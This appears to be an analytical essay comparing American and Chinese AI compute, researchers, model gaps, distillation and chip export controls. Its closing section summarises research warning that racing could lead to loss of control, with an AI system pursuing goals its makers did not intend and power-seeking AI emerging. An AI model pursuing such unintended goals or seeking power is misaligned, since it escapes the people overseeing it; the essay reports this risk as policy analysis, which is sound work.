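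Rented chips are harder to count. If a Chinese company trains a model on American-owned chips in Malaysia, ownership data count the chips as American and customs data count them as Malaysian. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to know who is renting such chips, and new American rules restrict the practice. There is no reliable public total, but Chinese companies would have needed to rent about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI did, to raise China's share of the world's compute from 10 to 20 percent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could pay that much from their other businesses, but the spending would be difficult to hide.

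Hidden clusters would distort a survey of data centres more than an estimate based on chip sales. If Huawei hid 50,000 Ascend chips, Epoch's sample of clusters would miss them, but its estimate of Huawei's sales would already include them. A secret cluster would change the total only if its chips were also missing from the sales figures, because they were smuggled or their production was unreported. So China could have a very large hidden stock only if the satellite surveys and the estimates of what SMIC and the memory makers can produce were both far off.

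### The companies that own American compute

Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which is two and a half times China's total, including smuggled chips. Meta had about 10 percent.

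The companies with the best-known models mostly rent their computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was renting the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, nearly as much computing power as there was in all of China. Anthropic was using the equivalent of at least a million. It has since agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older xAI data centre in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

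Much of the American total has little to do with frontier models. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Outside analysts thought Meta was using about half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025. The American lead is therefore smaller in compute used for frontier models than in total compute, though companies could move chips from advertising to training.

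Armed forces own very little of this compute. If Chinese companies own about 5 percent and the five American companies 71 percent, then companies such as CoreWeave and xAI own much of the remaining 24 percent. In Epoch's data, "China" means Chinese companies, not the Chinese state. The Pentagon's planned supercomputers still have no funding. The companies buying this compute are mainly competing for customers, and the American ones compete mostly with each other.

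A government can still have some power over chips it does not own. The US government could buy computing time, or perhaps use emergency laws to put its own orders first. Beijing has more ways to press its companies, but it has not so far pooled their chips. Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither the location of an activity nor the nationality of the company behind it is enough to establish government control. An American-owned data centre in the Gulf, for example, depends on both Washington and its host country. The American share of compute is therefore an upper limit on what Washington could use for a national project, and only a serious emergency would bring it anywhere near that limit.

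### When electricity would matter more than chips

China's clearest advantage is electricity. According to Heffernan's *A Linear Look at AI* (2026), China generates about 2.3 times as much as the United States and is adding generation faster. Yew and Wen, in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026), write of an "electron gap" that could help China make up for its weaker chips. China Money Network's *China's Data Center Boom* (2026), a summary of a CNN report, describes plans for nearly 90 data centres in the city of Ulanqab. The surrounding region has surplus wind and solar power, and developers face little of the local opposition they meet in the United States, where the grid is also old and strained.

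China can also build quickly. Everlyn and colleagues report that developers there can add 100 megawatts in 12 months, though Horinger's buildings each took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation.

But a country's computing power is limited by its chips or its electricity, whichever runs out first. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. At that rate, the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need 1.8 gigawatts, less than a tenth of China's existing data-centre capacity. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips less expensive to run. This helps Huawei, whose 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip one, but it does not increase Huawei's supply of memory or the number of working dies SMIC makes.

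The United States is closer to having the opposite problem. OpenAI ran about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, nearly twice as many as Horinger. At OpenAI's rate, running all 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026 would take about 26 gigawatts. The newest chips are more efficient and some will go abroad, but even an American share of 10 gigawatts would be a large addition to 56 gigawatts in a single year.

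American companies are therefore looking for more power, both at home and overseas. Plans for Meta's data centre in Louisiana include three gas turbines with a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts, about 13 times what Horinger uses. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a campus that could reach 5 gigawatts and will operate it with several American companies. If many overseas projects like this go ahead, the share of computing power located in America could fall while American companies' share stays the same.

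Europe 2031 forecasts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026, with a little under 70 percent of it American and 15 percent Chinese. The American data centres would need around 250 gigawatts, half of the roughly 500 gigawatts that the United States now generates on average. China's would need about 55 gigawatts, or 5 percent of what it generates. Even so, Europe 2031 expects chipmaking, above all the supply of EUV machines, to be the main limit on growth until then.

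Electricity already delays individual American projects, and on these figures it could limit the country as a whole by about 2030 unless power stations and transmission lines are built much faster. In China, chips will probably remain the limit until well into the 2030s. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argued in 2025 that China had a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it might have its own EUV machines by then while America ran short of power. That is possible, but both things would have to happen, and Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to be ready so soon. American companies have several years to build power stations, and they already know how.

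## Who has the researchers and the best models

Training a leading model takes skilled researchers as well as chips. China is much closer to the United States in researchers than in compute, and by one count it is already ahead.

### Where leading researchers come from and where they work

That count follows people who publish at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The think tank MacroPolo first did the count for the 2019 conference and repeated it for 2022. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang have continued its work in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the data came from OpenReview, the NeurIPS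 submission website, where researchers enter their own career histories.

The studies treat the country where a researcher took a first degree as his or her country of origin.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |
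| Have a Chinese first degree, among those working in the United States | 27% | 38% | About 42% |

The 2019 figures come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the 38 percent comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The 42 percent is that 38 percent plus a rise of four percentage points that Ma and Yang report. The earlier samples were much smaller (675 people in 2019), and published versions of the 2022 figures differ by up to four points, so small changes in the table mean little. But the share working in China nearly quadrupled in six years, far too large a rise to be sampling error.

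A count of authors misses people who do not publish, and the leading American companies now keep much of their best work secret. An engineer who has spent two years training models at OpenAI may not appear in it. Google ranked first among the institutions where these researchers worked in 2022, but Peking University ranked first in 2025, followed by Tsinghua University. Part of that change may be because Google publishes less. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release their training code.

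Other counts also show that China now publishes the most. At another large AI conference in spring 2026, authors in mainland China and Hong Kong produced more than half of the papers and authors in the United States about 32 percent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Stanford HAI found that China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. But American organisations produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 30. Building a notable model usually takes a lot of compute as well as good researchers, so we would expect these results if China led in researchers and America in chips.

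### How much America depends on Chinese researchers

In 2025, about 42 percent of the sampled researchers working in the United States had a first degree from China, while about 34 percent had one from America. The second figure is derived from Ma and Yang's findings that 13 percent of the whole sample took a first degree in America and 89 percent of those people work there. If all the Chinese-educated researchers in the United States moved to China, the share of the sample working in America would fall from 34 percent to about 20 percent, and the share working in China would rise from 41 percent to about 55 percent. China has no similar dependence on foreigners, since more than 95 percent of the researchers who work there also took their first degree there.

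The country where someone earned their first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai and went to Berkeley at 18 counts as American. Many of the researchers counted as Chinese have lived in the United States for decades, and some are American citizens, so it would be a mistake to think of them as Chinese researchers working temporarily in the United States.

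### Which way researchers are moving

Carnegie's figures on migration are easy to misread. Ma and Yang count 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China, down from 46 in 2022. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) presents this as people making opposite journeys. Ma and Yang also report that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures appear to be the number of researchers working in each country minus the number who took a first degree there, not one year's migration, so some of those counted may have moved twenty years ago. Of about 10,000 people, 34 percent work in the United States and 13 percent took a first degree there, a difference of roughly 2,100.

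To find out whether Chinese researchers are leaving the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries. Most stayed even though visa renewals were slow and American prosecutors charged a number of Chinese scientists in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

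A few departures can still matter a great deal. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left, returned to China after finishing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, although Apple wanted to hire him and he could have gone on to Stanford or MIT. In 2023 he founded Moonshot, the Beijing company whose Kimi models are now among China's best.

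The larger change is that fewer young researchers go to America in the first place. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The data do not cover people working in China, so they may omit many of the most relevant moves and cannot support the AI Index's statement that America has more AI talent than any other country. But Carnegie's figures also suggest a decline. Chinese-educated researchers in America fell from about 17 percent of the whole NeurIPS sample in 2022 to about 14 percent in 2025. Their share of the American group rose only because the rest of that group shrank faster.

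DeepSeek relies heavily on researchers who have stayed in China. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart looked at the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145, or 53.5 percent, had held positions only at Chinese institutions. The 80 researchers who had spent time at American institutions were the most cited, and most of them are now in China. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, just ten had held positions only at Chinese institutions, so experience abroad may matter more in the core team.

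Johnston and Zegart also found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is compatible with the 87 out of 100 who stayed in America, because the two studies chose their samples differently. Johnston and Zegart looked at people who write papers with DeepSeek, who mostly work in China, so their sample leaves out nearly all the Chinese researchers who settled in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in America in 2019, which leaves out anyone who had already gone home. Sheehan and Zhuang's study is the better guide to how many people return, and the DeepSeek study is better evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory largely with people it trained itself.

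Both governments are now pushing researchers toward China. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. Beijing has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, and Chinese AI companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, as Stan reports. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. The evidence so far suggests that the United States is losing future arrivals much faster than researchers already working there, so its advantage in people is likely to shrink over many years rather than suddenly.

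### Measuring the gap between models

The best public models are American. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). Estimates of how far the best Chinese models lag behind range from almost nothing to most of a year, mainly because people measure the gap in different ways.

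The gap looks smallest in benchmark scores. In the 2026 AI Index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent. According to an excerpt in Fortune (2026), China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead".

That figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. A model rated 40 points above another should win about 56 percent of the votes between them. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7 percent apart, but if Arena had added 1,000 points to every rating, the same two models would be 1.6 percent apart, so the percentage means very little. The votes measure which answer people prefer, and a few paragraphs of text rarely show which model would do better at a week of programming.

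Another measure is how long ago the leading American models were as good as the best Chinese ones are now. In late 2022 some experts put this lag at three years or more, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). It fell to months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and seemed to fall to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) also cites analysts who thought Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, could narrow the gap to weeks.

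That same month, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the lag at six to nine months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

Governments have also run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind US models on nearly every benchmark, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can develop a working attack from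 start to finish when given a known software flaw.

Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on tests of cyberattack ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes published this result days after newspapers reported that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed to weeks. The two claims concern different abilities. A company can train its model to do well on popular benchmarks and in conversation, but it has less chance to prepare for a government's security tests.

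Based on its own results, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in offensive cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, the institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

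### Why a small score gap can hide a large time gap

A gap in scores cannot be converted directly into time, because it depends on how hard the test is. In July, a gap of 44 percentage points in one set of cyber tests coincided with a lag of four to seven months, while a gap of 2.7 percent on Arena coincided with Anthropic's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag.

Suppose that a Chinese model always follows the same path as an American one, six months later, and that a model's odds of solving a typical benchmark task increase threefold every six months. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves half the tasks has odds of 1. Six months later its odds are 3, so it solves 75 percent.

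| Months since the start | American model | Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| 6 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 12 | 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 18 | 90% | 75% | 15 |
| 24 | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| 30 | 99% | 96% | 2 |

The gap shrinks from 25 points to 2, although China is exactly six months behind throughout. It shrinks because both models are running out of tasks that they cannot do, so the narrowing in the last three rows does not mean that China is about to catch up. A harder benchmark would show a large gap again.

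The last few percentage points on a test can also matter more than they seem. If a job takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes the job without a mistake about 61 percent of the time. At 96 percent per step, it does so only about 13 percent of the time.

Estimates in months can also mislead, because they usually compare release dates. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and the British institute notes that the Mythos model it used for comparison was not Anthropic's most capable. If an American company tests a finished model for three months before releasing it and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a four-month gap between the releases means the Chinese company finished its model seven months later. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but they have had more to gain from releasing quickly because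 they are trying to win users from better-known rivals.

The best current estimate is therefore that China's released models lag America's by about four to nine months, depending on the task, and that the gap between the laboratories' private models is somewhat larger. That is close enough for China to count as a serious competitor in models. But a six-month lag means only that America reached a given level six months earlier. If America paused, China might take longer than six months to catch up, because a follower that copies might slow down once there was nothing new to copy.

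### How know-how spreads through papers and open weights

The easiest way to learn a method is to read about it, as other laboratories did with Google's transformer. American companies now publish much less about how they train their best models, and American and Chinese researchers write fewer papers together. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that joint work on AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Chinese companies are now more open than American ones. DeepSeek's seven papers describe its methods in enough detail for American engineers to copy them.

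Publishing a model's weights goes further, because it gives away the finished product. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes if stored in four bits each. A company with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download them in a little over three hours. It would need at least 18 H100 chips to hold the model in memory, and more to serve many users at once, but it would not need a research team. It could retrain the model for its own purposes or remove its safeguards, and Moonshot could not take the model back.

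The weights don't show how to make the next model. A person who downloads them gets billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, like a finished program without its source code. Moonshot's engineers also know which data they used, in what order, and which ideas failed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups are content with the weights alone and build products on Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, often because they are cheap. AI know-how therefore now also moves from China to America.

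Beijing could reduce that flow, and has drafted export controls on models. It made a similar rule in 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. That gave it a say in whether ByteDance could sell TikTok to an American buyer. An algorithm that sits on a company's own servers is fairly easy to control, but controls on open-weight models would have to stop a company from publishing the file.

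Chinese companies would also suffer if Beijing kept the best models at home. Open weights have won them users and outside developers who would hesitate to send their data to a server in China. The companies would lose many of these users and developers, and American companies would have fewer cheap rivals. Beijing might accept that loss if it came to see the best models as military assets or feared what strangers could do with them. So far Chinese companies have kept releasing weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

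### Distillation

A company that cannot download a rival's model can still learn from its answers. It writes many questions, such as programming problems, sends them to the stronger model and saves the replies. It then throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to imitate the rest. This is a standard technique, and companies use it openly on their own models. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with help from its R1 model, to teach smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason step by step. American companies object when someone does this to their models without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

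In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, three Chinese companies it accused of using fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a House committee the same month.

Although these numbers are large for a customer, they are small compared with the data used to train a leading model, which is tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). If an average answer had 2,000 tokens, 16 million answers would total 32 billion, or less than 0.2 percent of a 20-trillion-token training set. A company therefore could not build a strong model from the copied answers alone. It would still need its own data and chips for the first and longest stage of training.

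But a small amount of good training data can matter in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason, use tools and carry out long tasks. DeepSeek's own 800,000 examples made much smaller models noticeably better at mathematics. Anthropic's accusation is therefore plausible even though the quantities are modest. The Chinese companies' claim to have done most of the work themselves is also plausible.

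The Chinese side has mostly denied the American accusations, which officials call groundless. In a 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained R1's base model on other companies' outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Other critics say it is inconsistent for companies that trained on millions of books and web pages without asking to object when someone trains on their models' answers. That complaint is fair, but it does not affect how much distillation has helped.

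No outsider can say how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Chhabra's figures imply that it has cut the American lead roughly in half, but Anthropic has not published a way to check them. If distillation matters as much as he thinks, the American crackdown should make Chinese models fall further behind in 2027. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, probably too early for the most recent measures to have had much effect, so its results do not settle the question. Tighter chip controls would also slow Chinese companies down, which will make it hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to the crackdown on distillation.

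### Staff moves and theft

Researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that was never written down. KrASIA reports that Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for Tencent. If an American laboratory has spent six months finding out that a promising method fails on very large models, a researcher who was there can save a new employer those six months in one conversation, without taking any files.

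Visa rules and security checks are making it harder for all but the best-known researchers to move between China and the United States. CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, a researcher at RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, as saying, "What stops moving is the tacit layer," meaning unwritten know-how. This could slow Chinese companies, but it would also hurt American ones considerably, because they have relied on Chinese newcomers for so much of their research.

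Stealing a model's weights would transfer the whole model at once, but no publicly known case shows that China has done this to a leading American model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied documents about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them. The case suggests that a thief may value the engineering more than any particular model, which will be out of date within a year.

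### What is hard to copy

The engineering is valuable because large training runs often break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A chip overheats, a cable fails or a memory error spoils a calculation, and the engineers have to find the fault and restart from the last saved copy. If the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's planned Huawei cluster failed as often as Meta's did, a training run that used all of them would stop about every 19 minutes. Engineers learn to handle this mostly by running large clusters, which few Chinese companies have had the chance to do.

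Experiments are even harder to copy, because they use compute. Suppose that testing one idea takes 1,000 chips for a week. In thirteen weeks, a laboratory with 100,000 chips for research can test 1,300 ideas, while a laboratory with 10,000 can test 130. If only one idea in a hundred works, the first finds thirteen improvements and the second finds one or two. But the second laboratory can learn about some of the other improvements from the first's papers, products and former employees, and then it has to test only the ideas it already knows are good.

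Following the leading AI laboratories takes far fewer resources than leading, which helps to explain how China can be only months behind with about a seventh of America's compute. A Chinese laboratory would also find it harder to overtake the leaders than to stay close to them, because once it drew level it would have to find the next improvements itself, with fewer chips.

Chinese laboratories also develop new methods of their own. DeepSeek found a way to train models to reason using less compute, and laboratories around the world have adopted it. A shortage of chips gives engineers a strong reason to look for such savings. But American companies can read about these methods and apply them on many more chips. To take a lasting lead without closing the gap in compute, a Chinese laboratory would need to make a large discovery and keep it secret, and the leading Chinese companies have so far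 published most of their discoveries.

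## What an uneven lead means for policy towards China

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its released models are four to nine months ahead. People who accept these figures still disagree about what to do. Some think America can safely slow down or regulate AI because it is ahead. Others want to widen the lead by keeping chips out of China. Critics reply that widening the lead would provoke the race it is meant to win. A fourth group thinks a country should negotiate while it leads. A government can act on several of these views at once. On 19 November 2026, for example, new American limits on China's access to chips took effect, and President Trump met Xi Jinping to talk about AI safety.

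### What safety rules would cost

In his 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much safety rules would reduce America's lead. He started from a ten-to-one American advantage in compute, which he thought was worth one to two years. He then looked at the main bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons.

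Two non-profit groups, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on public models, and Alexander put their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that extra staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1 percent. Alexander added another 1 percent for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which he expected to be demanded next. If training costs 2 percent more, a tenfold lead shrinks to about 9.8 times.

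The same sum works with newer figures. America has 72 percent of the world's recent AI compute and China about 10 percent, a ratio of 7.2. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have since 2024, each rise in costs also corresponds to a delay:

| Rise in the cost of training | American compute lead | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 times | None |
| 2 percent | 7.1 times | 8 days |
| 10 percent | 6.5 times | 5 weeks |
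| 100 percent | 3.6 times | 9 months |

The last row is close to a worst case that Alexander considered, in which his estimate is too low by a factor of ten and ten such rules pass. In that case, the rules could use up the whole lead in models. His argument is therefore convincing for laws like SB 53, but it does not show that America would keep its lead under any amount of regulation.

A rule can also delay a release directly. If a law made companies wait three months before releasing a finished model, the wait would use up a third of a nine-month lead, or three-quarters of a four-month one. The company could still use the model for its own research in the meantime, so its next model might not be late. Chinese companies would also have to wait three months longer to copy the model's answers. But American customers, including the armed forces, would get the model later. A government that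 wants both safety and a lead should therefore prefer rules that cost companies money, such as requiring more testing staff, over rules that delay releases.

Some safety rules might even help America stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander worries more about rules for the people who use AI, such as a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI discriminates. Such rules could slow adoption, where he expects China to compete hardest.

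He also argues that people who fear losing to China should worry much more about chip sales than about safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would be 10, and if Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips, it would be about 2. At the growth rate used in the table, a fall from 10 to 2 shortens America's lead by 21 months, compared with eight days for the safety rules. The difference is very large, though the comparison is rough because the ratios cover one year's new chips and not the whole stock.

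### Controls on chip sales since 2022

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022. *United States Announces Export Controls* explains that the rules also covered chips that foreign companies made with American technology. All high-end chips had some connection to the United States, so Washington could restrict Taiwanese factories as well as American companies. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits. Scharre told CNAS (2023), the think tank where he works, that the government wanted to cut China off from the best chips "without unduly constraining American businesses".

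Another rule, from November 2023, required a licence for sales to companies with headquarters in China, even if the buyer was a branch in another country. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. The 2023 requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips through branches in countries such as Malaysia, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department restated the requirement on 31 May 2026.

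Meanwhile, the government had relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Until January 2026, officials refused licences to sell it to China by default. Since then they have judged each application separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The seller must certify that there are enough of the chips for American customers, have them tested in the United States and check who will use them, including anyone who uses them remotely. An H200 does roughly twice as many calculations per second as Huawei's best chip of 2026, so large sales would have helped China considerably. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

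The newest restrictions cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For example, the New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor (cited in The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). The House of Representatives passed a bill on such arrangements in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). In November the Commerce Department acted without waiting for Congress. In the announcement, its Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing controls (BIS, 2026).

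The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a company needs to train a leading model.

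The department counts linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the chips among them. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

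### Whether the controls are working

A chip shortage was already hurting Chinese companies before the November rule. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 because it could not meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). A company in that position has to choose between serving more customers and training its next model.

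Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Suppose each new Kimi model is four months behind the American leaders at release. Over the six months before the next release, the lag grows from four months to ten, averaging seven. If the models come out once a year, it grows from four months to sixteen, averaging ten. The rule would then add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, or more if the new models were also further behind at release.

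Zhipu has also delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out.

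These reports deserve some caution. The sources are anonymous, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which has not happened. People close to a Chinese company might also exaggerate the damage to win sympathy or subsidies. Zhipu also found a partial way round its difficulties. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters but, according to the company, performs like a model three or four times as large.

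The rental market offers some independent evidence. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 for an hour has fallen from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19. Other things could explain a 7 percent fall. But if Chinese customers are leaving, American companies can rent the same chips more cheaply, which would widen the lead by leaving Chinese companies with less computing power and American companies with more.

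So the controls slow Chinese companies down, probably by months rather than years. By early December, the November rule had been in force for only about two weeks, which is too short to judge its effect.

### Whether a wider lead provokes a race

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in an October 2026 paper that trying to win the AI race is more dangerous than most hawks admit. They warn that America could lose, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether.

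China might reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues do not think Beijing is racing to superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the United States acts as though it already is. The United States would then have made China, which had mostly been following, determined to win.

War could come in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated that decision with its "dead hand" system, which could order a retaliatory strike if Soviet leaders were dead. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers, so both sides could go to war expecting to win.

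The risk of losing control is the newest of the three. An AI system might pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and a developer who ignores this problem can move faster than one who tries to solve it. Competition would also make safety research more secret and joint research harder. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Officials who cannot bear to lose the race might accept even a double-digit chance of losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that compares this temptation to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

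Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more formal argument about these dangers in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that Rendall and colleagues cite. They start from the hawks' assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true and both governments know it, the country that is behind has a strong reason to attack before the other finishes, and the leader has an equally strong reason to neglect safety. If the leader succeeds, whoever controls the system could use it against people at home, so even a victory might end American democracy. These dangers grow with the size of the advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, like the hunters in a stag hunt.

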